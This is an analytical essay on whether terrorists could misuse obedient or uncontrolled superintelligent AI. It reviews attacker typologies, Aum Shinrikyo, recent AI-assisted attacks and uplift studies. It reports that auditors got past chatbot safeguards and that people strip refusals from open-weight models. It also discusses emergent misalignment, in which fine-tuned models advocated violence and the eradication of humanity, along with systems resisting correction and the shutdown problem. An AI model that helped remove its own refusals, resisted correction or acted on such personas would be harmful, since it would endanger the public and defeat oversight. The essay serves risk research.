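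Herd also thinks that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first holders probably wouldn't stop others from building a similar system. They would have to sabotage other projects and then monitor the whole world, which might fail or start a nuclear war, and they may not have the nerve to try. More and more people would then come to hold an AGI that can improve itself, and eventually one of them would tell it to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

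The risk depends heavily on the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1% chance per year of ordering such an attack, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance that at least one orders an attack is about 5% in a year and 40% in ten years. With a hundred holders, it is about 63% in the first year. Herd similarly thinks that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

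Readers of the post saw a tension between its claims that the first attack wins and that preventing rivals is too difficult, since an attacker has to prevent rivals to win and stay on top. One reply is that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so cautious holders put it off and the worst holder goes first. Another reader doubts that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, and names biotechnology as the most likely exception. An advantage there would be enough for a holder who wants to kill everyone, since they don't have to win a war or rule anything afterwards.

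Herd's argument applies to anyone who holds a superintelligence, but terrorists add to the danger because they are harder to deter than states. He notes that the nuclear powers have so far survived a similar standoff, but there are only nine of them. A state refrains from attacking partly because retaliation could destroy its cities. Retaliation is much less of a threat to a hidden group, and it wouldn't deter someone who wants to die along with everyone else.

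A terrorist might not need to take over to cause a catastrophe. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, defines misuse as catastrophe caused by human decisions rather than by an AI that defies its operators. One of his examples is automated research that lets terrorist groups, or even individuals, develop superweapons quickly and in secret. He also notes that the surveillance needed to stop such people could grow into permanent totalitarian control. Martin rates the likelihood and severity of his scenarios, but says the ratings come from intuition rather than rigorous analysis.

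### Whether better control makes things worse

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that techniques that make it easier to align AI with human intentions probably do more harm than good, because they also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions. Yum expects more people to build harmful systems as a result, since militaries, governments and criminals have strong incentives to do so and a system that follows its user's intentions is more useful.

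In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that malicious use is a serious danger but objects to how Yum weighs the good outcomes of advanced AI against the bad. Many of the outcomes Yum lists, such as better cancer detection or more surveillance, would happen whether or not anybody solved alignment, so the comparison should count only the difference that alignment makes to each one. Yum's list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by an AI that nobody controls, which is the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent. He discusses misaligned systems, but only harmless ones, such as a virtual assistant that gives unhelpful answers about cheese.

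Whether obedient superintelligences would be more dangerous in terrorists' hands than uncontrolled ones depends partly on how many of the terrorists want to kill everyone, and on how many more terrorists would hold a superintelligence if it were obedient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an obedient system leads to extinction 90% of the time if its holder wants to kill everyone and 5% of the time if the holder has limited aims. An uncontrolled system leads to extinction 40% of the time with either holder. If one terrorist holder in ten wants to kill everyone, the average risk per holder is 13.5% with obedient systems (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) and 40% with uncontrolled ones. Obedience then increases the total danger only if it also roughly triples the number of terrorist holders. If more than about 41% of holders wanted to kill everyone, obedience would increase the danger even if it didn't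 increase the number of holders.

Kirk-Giannini is therefore right that Yum's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. But Yum is right that the number of holders won't stay fixed. He also argues that malicious people may try to build such systems if they merely believe that alignment is easy, and Kirk-Giannini doesn't answer this point. A group that wrongly believed this would start a system it couldn't control, so false confidence would add to the danger from uncontrolled systems.

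### Obedience against good values

Herd and Yum both worry about systems that obey whoever holds them. A system with good values would refuse to help with mass murder, whoever asked. In the territory example, Plan B was to kill everyone who might retake the land, and *d* was the weight the system gave to those deaths. An obedient system takes *d* from its holder's wishes, while a system with good values has a large *d* of its own that no order can reduce.

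Even with the technical problem solved, a developer could build either of the two. Any method that can point an AI at the flourishing of all thinking beings can also point it at any other goal, as *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, another forum post, infers from the orthogonality thesis. Somebody has to choose the goal, and a thief who has both the method and the model can choose a different one.

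This seems to be a strong reason for developers to train their models to have good values and not only to obey. Herd gives the main reason not to rely on values alone, which is that developers who notice they have made a mistake with an obedient system can tell it to stop and then correct it. A system that acts on its own values may resist correction when those values are slightly wrong, and the developers may learn of the error only when the system overrules them.

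A developer could combine the two by training a model to accept correction on most matters but refuse everyone a short list of things, including help with mass killing. The model would have to refuse even the developer's own staff, since otherwise a terrorist could pose as one of them or recruit one. The developer could still fix most of the model's mistakes, and the model would be less useful to anyone who stole it.

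How much protection a model's refusal provides depends on how hard the refusal is to remove. One participant in the discussion of Herd's post observes that people can easily retrain an open-weight model with good values to merely follow orders, with little loss of ability. If that remains true, good values protect only against holders who can't retrain the model. They would still be worth having, because retraining takes skill and time, but a developer who relied on them would also have to keep the weights out of terrorists' hands.

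### If the system takes orders literally

If the superintelligence took orders literally, a group with limited aims would be much more likely than an omnicidal one to get a result it didn't want. An order to keep a territory forever omits much that the group takes for granted, such as that its own members should live, while an order to kill everyone omits very little. A literal reading could still save people if someone omnicidal worded the order badly. A request for an Earth without humans might lead the superintelligence to move them elsewhere, and a request for an end to suffering might lead it to keep people alive but unable to suffer.

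Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that misreadings of this kind are a problem with an older kind of AI, which learns from a reward formula that imperfectly captures what its programmers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down. In another, a system that got points for hitting targets along a boat-racing course circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

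A *language agent* gets its goal from ordinary sentences rather than a formula. It consists of a large language model, which does most of the reasoning, and text files that list its goals, beliefs, plans and observations. Researchers tested such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program recorded what each agent observed, picked out the important memories, and prompted the language model to make a plan and revise it as things happened. One agent, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

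One would only have to tell such an agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, because the language model distinguishes stacking a brick from turning it over. One could also add limits in plain English, such as "Do not harm humans", and read the agent's plans before it acts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this might reduce the risk. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control if someone develops AGI. If language agents cut two of the four probabilities behind that estimate to a tenth of their original values and halve another, the chance falls to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it falls to about 1.9%. The result depends heavily on the size of the reductions, which the two philosophers assume for illustration and don't measure.

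They also set malicious users aside, and two of the benefits are smaller when terrorists control the system. A group planning violence would delete the sentence about not harming humans, and readable plans help only if somebody reads them and objects. A group with limited aims would have good reason to check that a plan wouldn't kill its own members, but it might not care about anyone else.

Rendall and colleagues raise the stronger objection that an AI can understand an intention without caring about it. A superintelligence could predict that Plan B would horrify the group and carry it out anyway, because it had learned to pursue the territory and not the group's approval.

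Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design for language agents partly addresses the risk that an AI will understand an instruction but not act on it as intended. A language agent's only goal is the sentence written in its file, and it acts on that sentence by prompting a language model for a sensible plan. As long as the model responds as a reasonable person would, an agent that understands the sentence will also act on it as intended.

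But the language model is also trained, and that training can go wrong too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to answer harmless questions helpfully. It also explained how to steal without getting caught. Its training data presumably included plenty of text about theft being wrong, but it seems to have learned to be helpful whether or not the help did harm.

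They also consider a future model that develops its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. They think this would be difficult, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and people could read anything it stored in the agent's memory. This argument works for the agents in Smallville, but it is weaker for a superintelligence, which could probably work out what its answers were for, and weaker still for a model that its developers trained to act as an agent.

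Even a system built to do what its holders meant would have a problem if they hadn't decided exactly what they wanted. A movement that demands eternal rule may never have considered whether a few survivors on another continent would threaten it, and its leaders and followers may disagree about who should live. Some researchers favour a system that does what its user means and checks with the user before acting. Checking would prevent many accidents, as long as the group answered carefully and hadn't told the system to stop asking.

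### If the system has goals of its own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California think every builder would end up in the last row of the table. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. Developers adjust a model's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it directly, and a system with goals very different from the intended ones might behave equally well there. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of the book, summarizes the next step of the argument as the claim that the vast majority of goals an AI might end up with are incompatible with human survival.

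If this is right, it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence. A doomsday cult and a careful company would get the same result, which would match the cult's aims only by coincidence. Terrorists would add to the danger just by being additional builders. They would matter more if governments agreed to stop building, because the remaining builders would be those who ignored the agreement.

The critic thinks the argument has some merit but doesn't justify so much confidence. In one of the critic's more hopeful stories, developers create AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then have those agents solve the rest of the alignment problem. This would work only if the developers wanted trustworthy agents and could tell whether they had them. A terrorist group probably meets neither condition, so the more one believes the hopeful story, the more it matters who builds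 the system.

Arguments for existential risk usually include the claim that people might be unable to switch off an uncontrolled system, because it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the informal and mathematical arguments for this claim in cases where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. It concludes that they all need substantial further assumptions and evidence. This is somewhat reassuring about a laboratory's system but less so about a terrorist's, because even an agent that always shuts down when asked is no safer if the only people who can ask are hiding it or want it to continue.

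The philosopher Michael Huemer takes almost the opposite view to Yudkowsky's. In his blog post *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, he argues that other humans are the biggest threat to human survival. He thinks that if a cheap and widely available technology could cause human extinction, someone would deliberately use it to do so. We know that such people exist, but nobody has yet encountered a murderous superintelligence. So even if a superintelligence had many safety features, people might still deliberately disable them.

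Huemer argues that an AI is unlikely to kill everyone by itself. Extinction would take a long and complicated plan with an answer to every human countermeasure, and a machine without desires wouldn't produce one through a programming error. If people did create a machine with real desires, they would probably make it benevolent. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee escape. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, reportedly had an IQ of 167, but he couldn't escape from prison. Huemer expects that people would give themselves huge advantages over any superintelligence before they started it, as a prison has over its inmates.

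The first of these reasons is weak, because a system doesn't need desires in Huemer's sense to carry out a complicated plan. A reader of his post points out that game-playing programs already act to maximise their chances of winning. The other two are reasonable when the builder is careful, but they depend on people wanting the machine to be benevolent and confined. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would want neither, and would let the machine out.

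Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Huemer about how good the methods for building a superintelligence will be. They could both be right about the consequences, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens when somebody builds one with poor methods, and Huemer describes what happens when somebody misuses one built with good methods. Better methods would make misuse more important relative to the danger from poor methods, which is the shift that Yum describes.

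### A terrorist group compared with a laboratory

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, gave an early account of AI that people make malevolent on purpose. They knew of hundreds of papers proposing ways to make AI safe, but none discussing how someone might deliberately make it dangerous. Their list of people who might try includes militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die by AI, and safety researchers who want to secure their own jobs.

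They suggest that reversing the usual safety advice would often produce a dangerous system. The builders would work in secret, avoid outside oversight, skip testing and give the system goals that nobody had checked for side effects. Most of this would come naturally to a terrorist group, which has to hide anyway, and it would save time. The forum discussion of malicious non-state actors also argues that a malicious builder could get ahead of careful ones by neglecting safety.

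But reversing safety advice would make a system harder to control. Pistono and Yampolskiy call an AI malevolent even if it is only indifferent to human needs, so their account doesn't distinguish a weapon that works from an accident that kills its makers. A group that wanted to kill everyone might not care which it got. A group that wanted to rule afterwards would need the same tests as a laboratory to find out whether its system would really serve its aims, and it would have fewer people and computers to run them.

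A group that managed to build its own superintelligence would therefore probably be unable to control it. It would have a better chance with a finished system that it had acquired, for example by theft or download, because the developer may have spent years making that system understand instructions and follow them reliably. Pistono and Yampolskiy raised part of this concern in 2016, warning that open-source AI might let people without much technical skill convert a safe product into a malevolent one. They added that openness also lets more people find and fix faults.

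A group that wanted help with mass killing would first have to remove the system's refusals, and this could also go wrong. Experiments with today's models show that training on harmful material can change behaviour far beyond the intended task. The group might end up with an obedient superintelligence that no longer refused, or with one whose goals had shifted in ways nobody chose. Without a laboratory's tests, it could easily believe the system was obedient when its goals had changed.

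## What past attackers wanted, tried and gained from AI

If a superintelligence obeyed its holders, the outcome would depend heavily on what they wanted. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a handful of people want everyone dead. The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to work out who they might be.

### Who would press the button

Torres asks who would press the button if every person on Earth had one that would destroy humanity. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be both omnicidal (wanting to kill everyone) and suicidal (not valuing their own survival).

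Most terrorists would not want human extinction. Nationalists, separatists and Marxists want to change the world, and they need people in it. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they expect to outlive them.

Three of the remaining types match the ideologies that Kallenborn and Ackerman name: apocalyptic believers, the most radical environmentalists and negative utilitarians. Torres also includes "idiosyncratic" attackers, who act on a private grievance, and suspects that they are the most numerous. Torres's main example is the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School, in which two teenagers killed 13 people. Torres estimates that their largest bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria.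 One of the teenagers, Eric Harris, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, according to *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists.

Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button. Nobody can check this, and a teenager's diary is weak evidence of what he would have done with a real choice. But the thought experiment fits an obedient superintelligence better than any existing weapon, because the holder would need little except the will to give the order.

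Torres's typology originally sorted people by motive. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) also sorts them by what they are trying to bring about. This is an improvement because two people can share a motive and want very different outcomes. Ted Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front both objected to what humans were doing to nature, but Kaczynski wanted industrial civilisation to collapse and the Front wanted humans to go extinct. The best-known cases fit Torres's four aims roughly as follows.

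| Aim | Case | Who was supposed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a large part of humanity | RISE | A small group of chosen people |
| Destroying civilisation | Ted Kaczynski | People living without modern technology |
| Starting a worldwide war | Aum Shinrikyo | The cult's members and people with "great karma" |
| Human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front | Nobody |

Only the last aim is extinction, but the other three could lead to it by accident, particularly if a superintelligence took its orders literally. If told to start the final war, for example, it might let everyone die because its orders didn't include keeping some people alive.

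Torres now also thinks researchers should combine the study of such people with the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", his name for the institutions that create most of the danger. As *Who shapes global risk* explains, Kemp argues that only large organisations such as armed forces, fossil fuel companies and technology companies have the resources to endanger everybody. Kemp is probably right about who could build a superintelligence, but somebody with far fewer resources could still get a copy.

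### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closer than any other known terrorist group to having the resources for mass killing. Estimates of its wealth in the mid-1990s range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion. It had thousands of followers, including graduates in chemistry, biology, physics and medicine, and it owned land and buildings where they could work with little police interference.

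The cult tried biological weapons first. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its effort as the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group yet discovered, but it failed completely. In 1993 members released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo and harmed nobody, because they had used a strain that veterinarians give to animals as a vaccine.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed account of what went wrong. They interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). That feel is a form of *tacit knowledge*, which is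 skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down.

Aum did better with the nerve agent sarin, though not as well as its budget would suggest. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three deliberate releases within about a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but the spraying equipment broke down and contaminated the people operating it. In June 1994 it killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo underground, where thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 suffered injuries. (Torres gives 12 deaths and up to 5,000 people sickened.)

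Aum killed thirteen people that morning, which is few for an organisation with that much money and years to prepare. Besides making the poison, Aum had to get it to a large number of people, and it did that badly.

The cult's persistence is more worrying than its skill. Bleek concludes that repeated failure didn't deter it. A similarly persistent group might spend years trying different ways to acquire a superintelligence, and would need only one of them to work.

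Aum is also the usual example of a group that wanted to exterminate humanity, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members in and out of prison after the attack. According to *Who shapes global risk*, he concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and that they wanted to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Torres's own 2016 account also says that Aum expected survivors. So the cult fails the button test. With an obedient superintelligence, Aum might have started the worst war in history while keeping its members safe, and humanity's survival would have depended on how well the shelters worked.

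### Plans without the means

RISE was much smaller. In the early 1970s, its founders, two college students in Chicago, planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with themselves and a few like-minded people. Other members informed on them, and the police arrested them in January 1972 before they had released anything.

The purge also made the two easier to catch, because they needed recruits to carry out the attack and to populate the world afterwards, and the recruits gave them away.

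*Who shapes global risk* describes the Gaia Liberation Front's stated mission as the extinction of all humans, on the grounds that people can't be trusted with the Earth. The Front preferred a pandemic that would infect only humans, since it thought mass suicide impractical and nuclear war too destructive to other species. It is not known to have carried out any attack.

In 2016 Torres could find no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. Some cults have killed themselves without attacking outsiders. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft would collect them. Other cults have wanted to destroy the world and survive. The people who most clearly wanted extinction were individuals or manifesto writers, and none of them had the means to cause it.

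Apocalyptic language can also mislead. *Who shapes global risk* cites the scholar Justin Meggitt, who warns that labelling groups "apocalyptic terrorists" produces false positives. Groups such as Islamic State argue internally about the end of the world, and they talk about it more when they need recruits or want to stop members from leaving. An analyst who took every such statement at face value would greatly overestimate how many people would cause human extinction if they could.

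### How much their failures prove

Some people clearly want to kill on an enormous scale, even if few want total extinction. In the cases above, the attackers mostly lacked competence. They couldn't make the weapon, couldn't deliver it, or couldn't keep the plan secret.

This is reassuring only as long as competence stays scarce. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attack takes ten independent steps and that a group has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If expert help raises the chance at each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Aum's history is evidence about groups that often fail at individual steps. A superintelligence could make such groups much more reliable, at least at steps that depend on knowledge and planning.

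Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson used a similar chain of steps in a 2020 model of biological attacks, which *Who shapes global risk* summarises. They found that powerful attackers pose more of the risk than weak ones, despite being far fewer, because weak attackers rarely complete every step. They acknowledged that this could change if technology made the steps much easier.

The known cases are also a biased sample. They include people who attacked, people the police caught and people who published their views. People who want to kill everyone but see no way to do it may never act or tell anyone, so researchers have little chance of counting them. A superintelligence could change these people's behaviour the most.

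But experts have overestimated terrorists before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls senior figures who predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons within five or ten years. American fears grew after somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress in October 2001. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, the letters killed five people and greatly influenced President Bush's thinking. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that terrorists since 9/11 have only experimented with crude CBRN weapons, which killed few people.

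Twenty-five years without the predicted disaster should lower estimates of the risk, but by less than one might expect. If the chance of an attack had been 11% every year, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of 25 years without one. The record makes it unlikely that the risk was very high, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was 5% a year or 0.1%.

It is also weak evidence about years in which attackers have different tools. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term *Lucretius problem* for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts write detailed catastrophic scenarios and then estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as an insurer would. This avoids relying only on the past, but it can lead analysts to treat impossible disasters as real risks, because they can imagine disasters much faster than anyone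 can check whether they are possible.

The article on the history of hype takes the danger more seriously this time because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. This is a fairly weak reason because executives, though they know more about their systems than politicians do, have a commercial interest in people believing the systems are powerful. What attackers have done with AI is better evidence.

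### What AI has given attackers so far

On 17 May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. He held anti-natalist views, meaning he thought it wrong to bring people into a world where they will suffer. *Who shapes global risk* connects the attack with *efilism*, an extreme form of this belief. Investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives.

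He is probably the closest to Torres's omnicidal type of all the attackers known to have used AI. He thought nobody should be born and used a chatbot to prepare violence. But a bomb at one clinic could not have threatened humanity's survival, and it isn't clear how much the chatbot contributed, since information about explosives was available long before chatbots. Federal prosecutors also accused another man of supplying him with chemicals, but that man died in custody before the evidence could be tested at trial.

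There is more evidence about one organised group, the Nigerian jihadists Boko Haram. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) presents interviews with 27 former members. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks, improve security and come up with new tactics. One idea was to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. Former members also said AI had played an important part in learning to arm drones. A former commander said AI "gives you accuracy", whereas learning by trial and error can be fatal.

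People usually acquire the hands-on skill that Aum lacked through trial and error. If AI can replace some of it, Aum's experience is a poorer guide to what the next group can do. But the interviews contain only what former members remember and choose to tell. They also can't show how many of the improvements Boko Haram would have made without AI, and the group was already one of the deadliest in the world. The interviewer says that none of these uses has yet led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind that AI safety experts fear.

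According to the same article, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used the programming tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested models on military and intelligence tasks and found that on some of these tasks they could do things that previously only a few highly trained experts could.

In spring 2026, American government auditors got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained from each, in less than 12 hours, information useful for planning an attack, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic pointed out that the auditors didn't test whether an ordinary internet search would have worked as well, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

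Many terrorism researchers expect AI to change terrorism only gradually. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's summary of the study in *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Terrorists have little time or money, and testing a new technology exposes them to surveillance and infiltration. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* similarly finds that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

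This argument works well for difficult tools but less well for a system that does the difficult parts itself. Such a system could be cheap and easy to use however complicated it was inside, as a chatbot on a phone already is. Like the doubts of Kallenborn and Ackerman, the argument applies more to building advanced AI than to using it.

Armed groups can take up a method very quickly once it is cheap and others have shown that it works. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. The same paper finds that armed groups have so far passed on human skill to each other rather than knowledge about AI. It concludes that AI can help with planning, but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

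### A trial with novices

An experiment can measure *uplift*, which is how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. It compares people who get the AI's help with people who don't. Interviews and police reports lack that comparison, so they can't show what would have happened without AI.

Hong and colleagues published the most relevant experiment in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use AI models while working through biology tasks that resembled producing a virus, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

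AI didn't detectably help novices complete the whole sequence, but only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. With so few successes, a standard calculation suggests that AI could plausibly have done anything from cutting the success rate by almost four fifths to nearly tripling it. A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result, because they did the analysis after the trial and the range of uncertainty includes no benefit. If the effect were real, though, it would matter because it would compound over several tasks. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three consecutive tasks, and success at one didn't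 affect the others, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. That is close to the largest benefit the main result allows.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Even a new trial would still only measure how well an AI can advise a beginner who does the work by hand. A superintelligence might instead find skilled people and deceive them about what they were making, or control laboratory equipment directly.

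### A forecast of the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by the computer scientist Stephen Casper and several colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out which decisions could have led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine predictions about how the first real one may occur, all of which could turn out to be wrong.

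They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an attack with 50 deaths. An attack just above the threshold would be very weak evidence about whether terrorists could kill everyone, though it could reveal which safeguards had failed and what kind of model the attackers had used.

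In the interview, Casper said he thinks the kind of harm is fairly easy to predict, since developers and government institutes already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He finds the evidence most convincing for cyberattacks, where he considers the best models superhuman at finding weaknesses. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has happened, but he mentions a case in India in which people consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin.

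The second is the model's source. Casper expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, or a poorly protected model that its developer keeps on its own computers. A developer that controls all access can leave dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check its inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about biological hazards. Casper thinks these measures are very effective together, though not perfect. Open-weight models lack the monitoring, and people regularly publish versions retrained not to refuse.

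Casper also estimates that open-weight models are only about six months behind the best closed ones. He thinks there are credible risks of a major attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now". This is one researcher's judgement, and he says it is hard to tie particular dangers to particular dates. His prediction about which kind of model attackers would use is easier to test. If they turned out to have used a closed model with all of these protections, he would have been wrong about where the danger was greatest.

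## Experiments and incidents with AI systems given narrow or harmful goals

A group that retrains a model for violence can't be sure what else the training will change. An AI with a modest goal may also break rules and seize resources to reach that goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Researchers can look for both problems in existing models, although none is a superintelligence. Since July 2026 they have also been able to study real incidents in which AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

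### Bad habits that spread

In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a fairly small set of examples. They used 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity.

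In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it isn't specific to code. They generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

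Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment without showing the model any bad answers. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for being inaccurate. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information than thousands of written answers. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona or other characters that weren't ChatGPT in their written reasoning.

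### How large the effect is

In several other studies, only a small minority of answers were misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, cites a rate of 4% for a model fine-tuned on misaligned code, and rates below 10% for versions of the open-weight models Llama and Gemma trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. It also reports two experiments with harmless training data, which found rates of 5.9% for a model trained on somebody's aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for one trained on scatological preferences.

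If harmless data can do as much damage as misaligned code, some apparent malice may come from fine-tuning that has destabilized the model. Domingues and colleagues raise a similar concern about how researchers measure misalignment. Usually, a second AI grades a model's answers to at most a few dozen questions. The resulting misalignment rate depends on which questions researchers ask, which AI grades the answers and where they set the threshold. This method can also count a model as misaligned when it has only become less competent.

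Researchers built a benchmark of 3,202 test items and applied it to eight open-weight models and thirteen sets of training data. For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also trained a control model on the same requests with good answers. The control models showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. The harmless-data experiments are consistent with this, because a model trained on strange tastes still learns to differ from the usual assistant, while a control model trained on good answers does not.

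The benchmark also measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, dangerous advice and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour had very different profiles. This matters a great deal for extinction risk, because a misaligned model that seeks control over people is far more worrying than one that tells a beginner to go scuba diving without training. According to Domingues and colleagues, earlier work found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice mostly gave harmful recommendations.

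### Why it happens and whether it lasts

The best-supported explanation for the misalignment is that the model adopts a role. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the ordinary model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

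In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open-weight models. By strengthening a single pattern, they could make up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, a model learns what villains are like from human writing, and later training on bad examples makes it act like one.

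Others think that a model infers an intention from the examples, or that the training process itself is the cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data, so nobody has compared them properly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is at least not random, because a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

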